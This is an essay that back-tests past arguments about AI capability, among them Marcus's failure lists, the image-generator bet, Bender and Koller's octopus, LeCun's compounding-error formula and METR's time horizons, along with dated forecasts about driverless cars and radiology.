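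In August 2020, Marcus and Ernest Davis published a list about GPT-3, Marcus's second such list. In one example, someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. In GPT-3's continuation, the drinker is dead. In another example, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and in GPT-3's continuation the host saws the door in half.

Alexander reran six of these as well, and gave the later GPT-3 4.5 marks out of six. In its answers, the drinker survived and the legs were taken off the table. It also correctly said that clothes left at the dry cleaner's were still there. It got half a mark for a story about a lawyer with stained trousers, in which it sent the lawyer to court in a bathing suit but said that this was not normally appropriate. It got no marks for suggesting that a boy who already has a top (the toy) would like a bottom.

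### Marcus's reply

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus accepted that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but argued that this didn't affect the underlying problem, which was that they had no cognitive model of the world. In his view, they had seen more sequences of words, and he and Davis could still easily make them fail. Other researchers had just found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question raised GPT-3's scores. On his first attempt with that phrase, Davis got GPT-3 to fail by asking when Sally's dead cow would be alive again. GPT-3 reasoned that a new cow takes nine months to be born, and answered nine months.

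Davis also criticized Alexander for rerunning only sentences that the old model had failed, which meant he could not see whether the new model had become worse at any others. This kind of selection can make a model seem to improve when it hasn't. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions correctly half the time, at random. It will fail about 50 of them. If the same model is then retested on those 50, it will get about 25 right, so its score on them will rise from zero to about 50%. When Davis tried the newer GPT-3 on all the questions from the August article, he found fewer absurd answers and some new correct ones, but some answers had also become worse. The overall improvement was smaller than Alexander's six questions suggested.

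Chance doesn't explain the longer trend. In a 2025 comment thread on Astral Codex Ten, a reader told Marcus that current models handled all the reasoning examples from his GPT-2 article correctly. One example says that everybody in Springfield loves Susan and that Peter lives in Springfield, and the model concluded that Peter loves Susan. Marcus answered that examples that have been public for years are a poor test of general ability, because developers can train on them.

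Alexander had conceded a more basic point in 2022, that a chatbot can be fixed to handle a critic's example and still lack real intelligence. His example was ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. If someone says "Hello" to it in the middle of an hour-long conversation, it says "Hello" back and tries to start again. A critic could cite this as evidence that ELIZA has no real intelligence, and would still be right if a programmer released an ELIZA 2.0 that asks why the user is saying hello now. Alexander therefore claimed only that none of Marcus's examples showed Marcus was right about GPT-3, not that Marcus was wrong.

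Whether Marcus was right depends on what we take him to have predicted. If he meant that models trained mainly on text would go on failing these questions, he was wrong within about two years, although he did not quite say that, since he wrote "so far" and recommended looking at alternatives. He was right if he meant only that critics would still find easy failures in the next generation. His claim that the models have no model of the world implies nothing definite about any single answer.

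Alexander's rerun is also weaker evidence for scaling than he suggested. He described the later GPT-3 as a bigger version, but OpenAI had also used human feedback to train it to follow instructions, so his comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from size.

### Old failures and new models

Marcus at least tested new models when he could get access to them. Other researchers often cited an old model's failures as though they applied to every model since. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) gives several examples from language research. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang altered the passages in a reading test in ways that fooled neural networks but not people. The best system they studied scored 39 out of 100 on one set of altered passages and 50 on another. By 2019, a newer model scored 69 and 77 on the same sets, making about half as many errors. Yet a prominent 2020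 paper cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

Part of the problem is that careful analysis takes time. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers on such models' weaknesses from a 2021 conference. None of them examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five examined only BERT, which Google released in 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a later model of very similar design, got 96%. Anyone who reviewed the published research would have compared the successes of the newest models with the failures of models from years earlier.

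Bowman proposed that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best available, and whether the testers set out to trick it or a model like it. He deliberately proposed no matching rule for successes. Developers try to keep successes and remove failures from one generation of models to the next, so an old success is a better guide to a new model than an old failure. A single model's success at a task also disproves the claim that no model can do it, whereas a single model's failure does not prove that claim.

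Marcus's lists clearly came from testers who had set out to trick the model. "Ernie and I like to break things," he wrote. As Bowman points out, if a model makes any mistakes, someone can collect them into a test on which it scores zero. Someone could do the same to a careful person, because on many language questions even well-qualified people sometimes disagree with the majority answer. A score of zero on such a test doesn't show how often the model fails on ordinary questions.

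This does not mean that researchers should ignore failures. Bowman also criticises hype, including a well-known claim that machine translation had reached human quality. He asks researchers to hold negative claims to the same standard of evidence as positive ones.

### The bet on image generators

The rerun of Marcus's questions was part of an argument about pictures. Alexander had asked DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, to design a stained-glass window showing a library, where a woman stands with a raven perched on her shoulder and the bird holds a key in its beak. It drew most of the right things but combined them wrongly, and in one attempt produced a creature half human and half raven. Researchers call the missing ability compositionality, which means working out a whole from its parts and how they fit together.

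Alexander expected a slightly better language model to solve most of these problems, perhaps within a few months. A reader called Vitor disagreed. He thought DALL-E lacked the internal model of the world needed to handle such descriptions, and that truly solving the problem was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level general intelligence.

They bet $100 in June 2022 on what the best image generator could do three years later. It would make ten pictures for each of five descriptions. Besides the raven, the descriptions included a cat in a top hat, a llama with a bell on its tail, an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, and a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five, one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. If they disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

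Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (September 2022) announced an early victory. Google's model Imagen did not draw people, so Alexander had replaced them with robots. He thought Imagen had succeeded with the cat, the llama and the basketball.

Surge AI, a data-labeling company, asked ten of its workers to check the pictures. Nine approved the best picture of the cat. The ten split evenly on the llama, because the bell looked more like a globe. Nobody thought the robot looked like a farmer or was inside a cathedral, and most of the basketballs looked orange. The company also asked workers to guess the descriptions from the pictures alone, and none of the guesses it published included a bell on the llama's tail. Alexander probably found the details easier to see because he knew what to look for. He withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

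In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, Marcus (2022) also complained that Alexander had used only five descriptions, allowed ten attempts at each, and picked the best of several models. A larger test, Winoground, already existed, with 1,600 items. It asks a system to match pictures to captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "plants around a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb around plants". People got about 90% right, and no model that Winoground's creators tested did much better than chance.

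The ten attempts make more difference than they might seem to. Suppose a model draws each scene correctly only one time in ten. The chance that at least one of ten pictures is right is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65,

and the chance of succeeding on at least three of the five descriptions is then about 77%. A model that got nine pictures in ten wrong would usually have won the bet.

| When | Model | Scenes correct | Judge |
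|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander |

Surge AI's *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* reports that the company's workers also rejected all 50 pictures by Midjourney, another popular image generator. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) recounts that forecasters had put the chance of a win by the end of 2023 at 62%, and that some were furious with the judge.

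Gwern agreed in 2025 that Alexander had won. GPT-4o had drawn all five scenes correctly on the first attempt, which is much stronger evidence than the terms of the bet required. A model that drew each scene correctly one time in ten would get all five right on the first attempt only once in 100,000 tries.

Vitor's argument therefore fails its back-test. GPT-4o did what he had thought would take general intelligence, and hardly anyone believed that it had that. But Alexander's first guess of a few months was wrong too. *Adventures in pixel space* (davidyat.es, 2025) may be the earliest report of GPT-4o managing one of his scenes. It appeared at the end of March that year, almost three years after he made the guess.

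Alexander also took the result as support for a larger view that understanding is just pattern-matching at a deeper level. Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), conceded the bet but objected to this inference. He argued that success with five descriptions doesn't show that a model has mastered compositionality in general, and that these five had been public for three years. He asked GPT-4o for five characters in a row on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It got details wrong four times running. Alexander had also found that GPT-4o couldn't get everything right when he asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key.

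But memorisation can't explain all of the improvement. Marcus reported that GPT-4o correctly drew a nightclub where a scientist balances a red basketball on a blue frisbee, a scene he seems to have invented. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten said that GPT-4o had also drawn altered versions of two examples Marcus used against image generators in 2022. One was a horse riding a cowboy instead of an astronaut. By April 2026, ChatGPT Images 2.0 could draw a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle (Willison, 2026). The models had learned something general about arranging objects, though in 2025 they still made mistakes when a description had too many parts.

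### The octopus on the telegraph line

Marcus started from a model's mistakes and inferred a deeper fault. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, went the other way, starting from a definition of meaning. They use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation M between the set E of expressions and the set I of communicative intents:

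M ⊆ E × I.

Each pair (e, i) in M links an expression e to an intent i that a speaker can use e to convey. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. Since intents are about something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants open, a learner trained only on expressions never gets a complete pair. Bender and Koller conclude that a language model, which they define as a system trained only to predict strings, "cannot in principle" learn meaning.

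Their thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the underwater cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

O goes undetected as long as A just wants to chat, because replies to small talk only have to fit the conversation. Next, A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks B to build one. O has never come across a coconut or a rope, so it repeats something B often said, "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, an angry bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. O doesn't know what any of these words refer to, so it can't give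 useful advice, and A would discover the deception if she survived.

Bender and Koller tested a real language model, GPT-2, by giving it a version of the plea for help, and printed the first five completions. In one, the advice was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. In another, it was to place the sticks overhead, after which the victim's heart would stop and they would feel no fear. In a third, it was to strap the sticks to one's chest. GPT-2 had learned which words tend to appear near bears and sticks, but none of this advice would have helped A.

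The paper's appendix also reports five completions of "Three plus five equals". Four of them gave a number: seven, six, ten and five. Bender and Koller wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM" (language model).

### The answers and the meaning

That remark about sums is a checkable prediction, and it was already false when the paper appeared in July 2020. OpenAI had published its paper on GPT-3 at the end of May. As Alexander noted in a second reply to Marcus on Astral Codex Ten, its creators listed three-digit arithmetic among its new abilities. GPT-3 was still weak at longer calculations, but it could easily add three and five. OpenAI had then trained it only to predict text, so it was a language model by Bender and Koller's definition.

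Current chatbots answer "eight" to the sum and respond to the bear with ordinary safety advice, such as not running away and using the sticks to look bigger. The sum is the better test of the argument, because advice about bears is common on the internet, so the emergency is less new to a chatbot than it was to the octopus. Developers have since trained chatbots on human feedback and often on pictures, and Bender and Koller allowed that a system could learn some meaning from such data.

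Guerzhoy's taxonomy of sceptical arguments distinguishes claims about learning from category errors, and Guerzhoy finds one of each here. The claim about learning is that a model with no connection to the world won't form an accurate picture of it, and will therefore write false things. The category error would be to regard any amount of text prediction as learning meaning, and this has no consequences for what a model writes.

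Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, suggests how the octopus might do better than expected. Many theories of life on the islands would fit the messages, but O could prefer the simplest one. Astronomers were in a similar position. They could observe the stars but not touch them, and Kepler worked largely from data that Tycho Brahe had collected. Simplicity is not a perfect guide, since the first models in which the Earth moved predicted the sky less well than the best Earth-centred ones. But Guerzhoy sees no clear reason why O could not eventually reach a good theory. He thinks Bender and Koller overlooked this possibility when they ruled out arithmetic.

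A defender could say that arithmetic was a badly chosen example. Text shows how number words relate to each other more directly than it shows how a rope feels, so a model might learn to add without learning anything about ropes. That is a fair reply, but a defender who makes it has given up the prediction, because Bender and Koller had described arithmetic as an external world that language must be connected to, and a system without that connection still got the answers right.

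Another possible defence is that text from the internet isn't pure form. Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on Java programs could not learn what the programs do, because it never sees them run. But they concede that public code includes tests that list inputs with the correct outputs, which could give the model partial access to meaning if its developers equipped it to recognise them. Web pages are similarly full of sums with their answers, questions with replies, and descriptions of what happened when somebody did something. If these count as access to meaning, the argument no longer applies to language models trained on the internet. If they don't, the argument applies, but its prediction about sums was wrong.

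Bender and Koller say that the amount of text makes no difference, and that without meaning, O would have to memorise infinitely many replies to keep giving sensible ones. This follows if meaning requires a link to the world and text doesn't provide one. But GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2 trained on more text, and it could do sums that GPT-2 could not. More text did improve the answers, whether or not it brought any meaning, and this is a further problem for the prediction.

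None of this affects the claim about meaning itself. Bowman considers it sound under some common definitions of meaning, but notes that it gives no basis for predicting how well a model does on tasks that take place entirely in text. Under those definitions, a translation system could build a rich internal model of the world from text alone and still count as working without meaning.

Bender and Koller's discussion of translation supports this reading. Some researchers had built translation systems from separate collections of text in two languages, without any paired sentences. Bender and Koller wrote that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, that would seem to contradict their conclusion, but that it might only mean accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Someone who reasons this way can accept any performance and keep the claim. In a talk four years later,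 Bender (2024) still held that language models have "nothing like understanding". On her definition, ChatGPT's success in the meantime gave her no reason to change her mind.

People who cited the paper often treated the two claims as one. Bowman mentions one group who cited it to justify a new way of training language models. Their method still used only text, so if Bender and Koller were right about meaning, it could not have helped.

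### What a list of failures can show

A list of failures is the simplest argument in this debate to back-test. It includes a system, a question and the right answer, so testing it doesn't require deriving a deadline or agreeing on what "understanding" means. Alexander needed only access to a newer model. But the result is weak evidence about whether models understand anything, because a newer model would probably fix the listed mistakes either way.

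Suppose, for illustration, that the next model has a 90% chance of correcting most of the items on a list if it has some understanding of the world, and an 80% chance if it has none but has seen more text. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1, so the corrections should hardly change anyone's mind. New failures are just as uninformative. Both sides expected Marcus to find mistakes in GPT-4, and when he offered to bet that he could do it within a day, Alexander declined because he agreed.

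Comparing GPT-3 with people is more useful. Alexander put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, while GPT-3 got 63%. He asked whether she had a model of the world. One child is a small sample, and the comparison disadvantaged GPT-3 because Marcus and Davis had chosen the questions to defeat language models. Still, if her mistakes don't show that she lacks a model of the world, similar mistakes by GPT-3 can't show that it lacks one without further argument.

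Marcus denied that he had claimed to prove anything. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), he described the failures as evidence and put the probability that AI needs a fundamental change of approach at 90%. Alexander's figure was 60%, so the two disagreed less than the tone of their exchange suggested. Marcus also said he would post a video admitting he had been wrong if a GPT-10 that was just a bigger GPT-3 could read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters.

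This is a better test than any list of questions, because it specifies an ability without fixing the questions in advance. But it applies only to a model that differs from GPT-3 solely in size, and developers have since changed their training methods too. In 2025 Marcus restated his main claim, saying that more training data alone would not stop models from making false statements and reasoning poorly. Nobody can now test that claim on the leading models, because none of them relies on more data alone.

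The effort it takes to find a failure may be a better measure of AI's limits than the failures themselves. In 2022 Marcus thought it might take three paragraphs to break GPT-4, when one had been enough for GPT-3. In 2025 he needed less than an hour to find half a dozen scenes that GPT-4o drew wrongly, in ways he thought a teenager would notice. He predicts that such examples will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. That forecast has a date and doesn't depend on any particular question, but testing it would require agreement beforehand on what counts as easy.

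## Long answers and the argument that small errors multiply

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that language models fail because they write their answers one token (a short piece of text) at a time. If every token carries a small risk of an error the model can't recover from, a long enough answer will almost certainly go wrong.

LeCun presented the argument in NYU's *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, a public debate on 24 March 2023. In posts that the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* preserves, he defined e as the probability that any generated token "exits the tree" of correct answers. The tree contains every sequence of tokens that could still become a correct answer. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

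P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If e is 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time and one of 1,000 tokens about 0.004% of the time. LeCun accepted that training could make e smaller, but wrote that it could not eliminate the problem. He wrote that a solution would need models that stay fluent without generating text one token after another.

A year later, in a Harvard lecture titled *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) showed the same formula on a slide that called such models "doomed" and the fault "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Another slide listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things the models were not good for. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, he was still calling them doomed in September 2025. The formula is one part of his wider argument that language models are a dead end.

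### The longest answer to expect from a 2021 model

The argument applied just as well in 2021, since GPT-3 also wrote one token at a time. A tester needs a value for e to get a prediction from the argument, and LeCun's slide doesn't give one.

Results from 2021 allow a rough estimate. When Cobbe and colleagues had a 6-billion-parameter model write out its working for school word problems, it got 20.6% of them right. If a typical solution took about 100 tokens, and every failure came from a token going wrong, then (1 − e)¹⁰⁰ = 0.206 and e is about 1.6%. The longest answer with an even chance of being correct is

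n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.69 / e,

or about 44 tokens. A 1,000-token answer would be right about once in seven million attempts. Even if the best model of 2021 made only a tenth as many errors, it would have had an even chance only up to about 440 tokens, which is less than a page.

A sceptic at the time also had some reason to think the formula underestimated errors in long answers. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) tested how accurately two versions of GPT-2 estimated the probability of whole sentences. Their error grew faster with sentence length than it would have if each token had added the average error.

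By 2026, models were reaching correct answers after chains of thought tens of thousands of tokens long, and completing software tasks that take people hours. The argument therefore fails its back-test if it assumes that e stays near its 2021 value. LeCun allowed that e might fall, but in that case the formula makes no prediction about 2026 without a forecast of how far e would fall. The formula does not rule out a fall to about 0.007%, some 230 times lower than the 2021 estimate, which would give a 10,000-token answer an even chance of being correct.

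The claim about a major redesign is easier to judge, because leading models still generate one token after another, the feature LeCun said they would have to abandon. His defenders can count training by reward and the use of tools as a redesign, but these aren't the changes he described in 2023.

### Errors that a model can repair

Suppose a model working through a problem writes that 17 × 6 is 112. A few lines later it checks by adding 60 and 42, gets 102, and continues with the correct figure. The wrong product is still in the text, but the final answer is right. By LeCun's definition, the mistake didn't take the response outside the tree of correct answers, so it shouldn't count towards e.

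The weakest point of the argument is its error rate. The formula requires the rate of mistakes that can't be corrected later, but a figure like 1% is plausible as the rate of mistakes of any kind. Miranda (2026) draws a similar distinction in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepting the algebra but leaving open whether errors in real systems are independent and unrecoverable.

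Correcting mistakes makes a very large difference to long answers. The table assumes that each token has a 1% chance of introducing a mistake and that corrections take up no space and cause no new mistakes.

| Mistakes noticed and corrected | Effective e | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 0.001 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
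| 99% | 0.0001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A model that makes about ten mistakes in a 1,000-token answer but corrects 99% of its mistakes gets the answer right about 90% of the time. The chance of a right answer still falls towards zero as answers get longer, but it takes 100 times as many tokens to fall as far as it would without correction.

In a 2024 interview, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked LeCun whether the process might correct itself. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recalls the exchange and notes that LeCun called independence between errors a strong assumption. It was reasonable then to doubt that models would learn to correct themselves, because the web pages they trained on rarely show a mistake followed by its correction. Developers got around this by training models on problems with checkable answers. The model makes its own mistakes on these problems,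 and training rewards the attempts that recover from them.

A coding agent, a language model that can run programs and edit files, has a further advantage. Its product is the program rather than the text it wrote along the way, so it can run the program, see that it fails and fix the faulty line.

Some researchers still consider the problem serious. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) describes the model's inability to take back an early error as the main structural weakness of writing token by token, and proposes a training method that lets models erase faulty steps. This weakness is a reason to improve how models correct errors, and such methods make it harder to treat e as permanent.

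### Independent errors and equal steps

The formula also assumes that the chance of a mistake at one token doesn't depend on earlier mistakes. In fact, earlier mistakes can make later ones more or less likely. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) looked at how models predict the last digit of a product. That digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so earlier errors in the answer shouldn't matter. Yet the models predicted it more accurately when given the correct earlier digits than when continuing from their own. The paper suggests that a model may detect that the text so far is wrong and continue in the same way, since it was originally trained to continue text. For such a model, the formula is too optimistic.

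Some tokens also matter more than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a small share of "key tokens" account for most of the risk, and cites a finding that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend meaningfully on distant context. Suppose only 90 tokens in a 1,000-token answer can ruin it, and each goes wrong 1% of the time. The answer is then right about 40% of the time instead of almost never. But this gain depends on the important tokens being no harder than the rest. If the ten mistakes expected in 1,000 tokens all fall among those 90, the chance of success drops back to about 0.002%.

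Whether a mistake matters also depends on what counts as a correct answer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), which treats multiplying errors as a serious concern, counts an output as acceptable if it is close enough to a reference answer. An essay can be worded in many acceptable ways, but one false step may invalidate a proof.

### METR's time horizons

If errors multiply as LeCun argues, models should succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measured this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The paper introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time.

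METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's probability of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people. The tasks mostly involve programming, machine learning and computer security, and a program can score them.

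Models do succeed less often on longer tasks. In early 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks that take people 59 minutes, but it reached 80% only on tasks that take them 15 minutes. The paper also found that the task length at which the best models succeed half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### Ord's half-life

The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that these results resemble radioactive decay. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

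S(t) = 2^(−t/T).

T is then the agent's half-life. The formula is the same as LeCun's, but with length measured in minutes of human work instead of tokens. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

The model predicts horizons at other levels of reliability. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, fairly close to the measured 15, and a 99% horizon of less than a minute. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

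People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded at about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour ones. At a constant rate, their success would have halved every 1.5 hours, falling to 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which seems to be a mistake.) People may be better at correcting their own errors, though Ord pointed out that a mixture of people with different abilities would produce a similar curve.

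In February 2026 he withdrew the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a curve with one more parameter, k. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, it is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k).

The failure rate is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. On a task four times as long as its horizon, an agent with a constant rate would succeed 6% of the time, while one with a k of 0.6 would succeed 20% of the time. So compounding is slower than the simple formula implies, at least on METR's tasks. But k hardly changed as models improved. Their gains came from a failure rate that was lower at every stage of a task.

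### How far the error rate has moved

The table converts some of METR's horizons into Ord's original terms. The last column treats the failure rate as constant, so it is only a rough summary of each model.

| Model | METR published its horizon | 50% horizon | Failures per minute of human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 59 minutes | 1.2% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 0.5% |
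| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes | 0.24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 0.1% |

The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026), an interview with one of the researchers, and the figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. By early March, she thought that was much too conservative.

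The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the bottom of that range is more than five times the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it also began warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 tasks in the suite take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

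Other analysts have tested how much the results depend on METR's methods. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation in method tested, but that errors in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the systems hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, a plateau that a constant failure rate can't produce.

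A task's length also explains only part of its difficulty. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, which is close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If each attempt were an independent coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would give six identical results. Some tasks must therefore contain an obstacle that the model almost never gets past, while others of the same length do not.

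The same unevenness appears in ordinary work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with the companies' own data. For the same models at 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's data implied and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam addresses, but work without a clear specification or an automatic score is probably also harder for the models.

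LeCun's argument is strongest when nearly every attempt must succeed. If Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant failure rate gives it a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. With a k of 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 37 seconds. Ord notes that the type of curve METR uses gives a horizon about 20 times longer than that, and that the data can't settle which is right. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reports a 98% success rate on the 82 tasks that take people up to four minutes. That suggests a short 99% horizon, but with so few tasks, one or two faulty ones could account for the failures.

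Longer projects are difficult for models even when less reliability is required. In June 2026 METR judged that Claude Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The formula is consistent with that judgement, because the chance of success at any given error rate falls as the work gets longer. But it was equally consistent with earlier models' failures at hour-long tasks, and it did not predict that the error rate would soon fall far enough for models to complete them.

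## Driverless cars and radiology, where the optimists' dates failed

Most of the arguments tested so far were too pessimistic about AI. Two others from the 2010s were too optimistic, and they are easy to test because they included dates. Executives promised driverless cars by about 2020. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said AI would outperform radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, within five years or perhaps ten.

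### The case for driverless cars by 2020

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory, keeps a list of 20 forecasts about driverless cars that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reports that none has come true. Jaguar Land Rover, for example, had promised fully autonomous cars by 2024. In 2024 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said fully autonomous driving would start the next year. Brooks (2025), in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, counts 2024 as the 11th year in a row that Musk had made this promise.

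The reasoning behind such forecasts went roughly like this.

1. Test cars already drive themselves for long distances.
2. Better software and more testing will deal with the remaining problems, and the roads can stay as they are.
3. Therefore cars will soon drive themselves wherever people drive now.

The first premise was true by 2015, but it had been true in a weaker form for decades. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, recalls a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich. Applied to that year, the argument would have implied driverless cars in the early 1990s, so it had already failed a back-test before the executives used it. They could reply that sensors and image recognition had improved enormously since 1987. That was a good reason to expect driverless cars sooner than before, but not to expect them by a particular date.

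The journalist Timothy B. Lee offered a slower forecast at the time. He thought a breakthrough in computing typically takes 30 years to go from first prototype to commercial ubiquity, a rule of thumb quoted in The Dish's *The Laboratory Lag* (2013). Lee counted from 2005, when a car first drove itself a long way, which gives about 2035. Counting from the Munich car gives 2017, so the forecast depends heavily on which demonstration we treat as the prototype.

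### Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists

Hinton told his audience that people should stop training radiologists, whom he compared to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. *AI versus MD* (Mukherjee, 2017) quotes him repeating the forecast to the New Yorker, including the remark "It might be ten years." A commenter on *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton* calculated that the ten years would end in November 2026.

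His argument had more steps than the one about cars.

1. Neural networks get better at recognising images as they train on more of them.
2. A network can train on far more scans than a radiologist will see in a career.
3. So within five to ten years, networks will read scans better than radiologists.
4. Reading scans is most of what radiologists do.
5. Therefore hospitals will not need new ones.

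The economist Joshua Gans was in the room when Hinton made the argument, and found it compelling. He now separates the prediction about reading images, which was within Hinton's expertise, from the advice about training radiologists, which depended on how hospitals work.

Some evidence soon supported the prediction about images. In 2017 CheXNet, a model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes how good test results had misled people in this field before. In trials in the 1990s, radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) more accurately with help from a computer program. US regulators approved such programs in 1998, and by 2010 clinicians were using them on about 74% of the country's mammograms.

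Researchers then examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 American clinics. At the seven clinics that had adopted the software, doctors did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. One likely reason is that doctors relied on the program too much. In a 2004 experiment, specialists reading with its prompts found barely half of the cancers, while others reading the same films without it found 68%. Someone who had applied Hinton's reasoning in 1998 would therefore have expected too much of the software. Its failure showed that a trial result might not carry over to a clinic, but the old programs were far cruder than deep learning, so it didn't show that Hinton was wrong about images.

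### From one performance to a whole job

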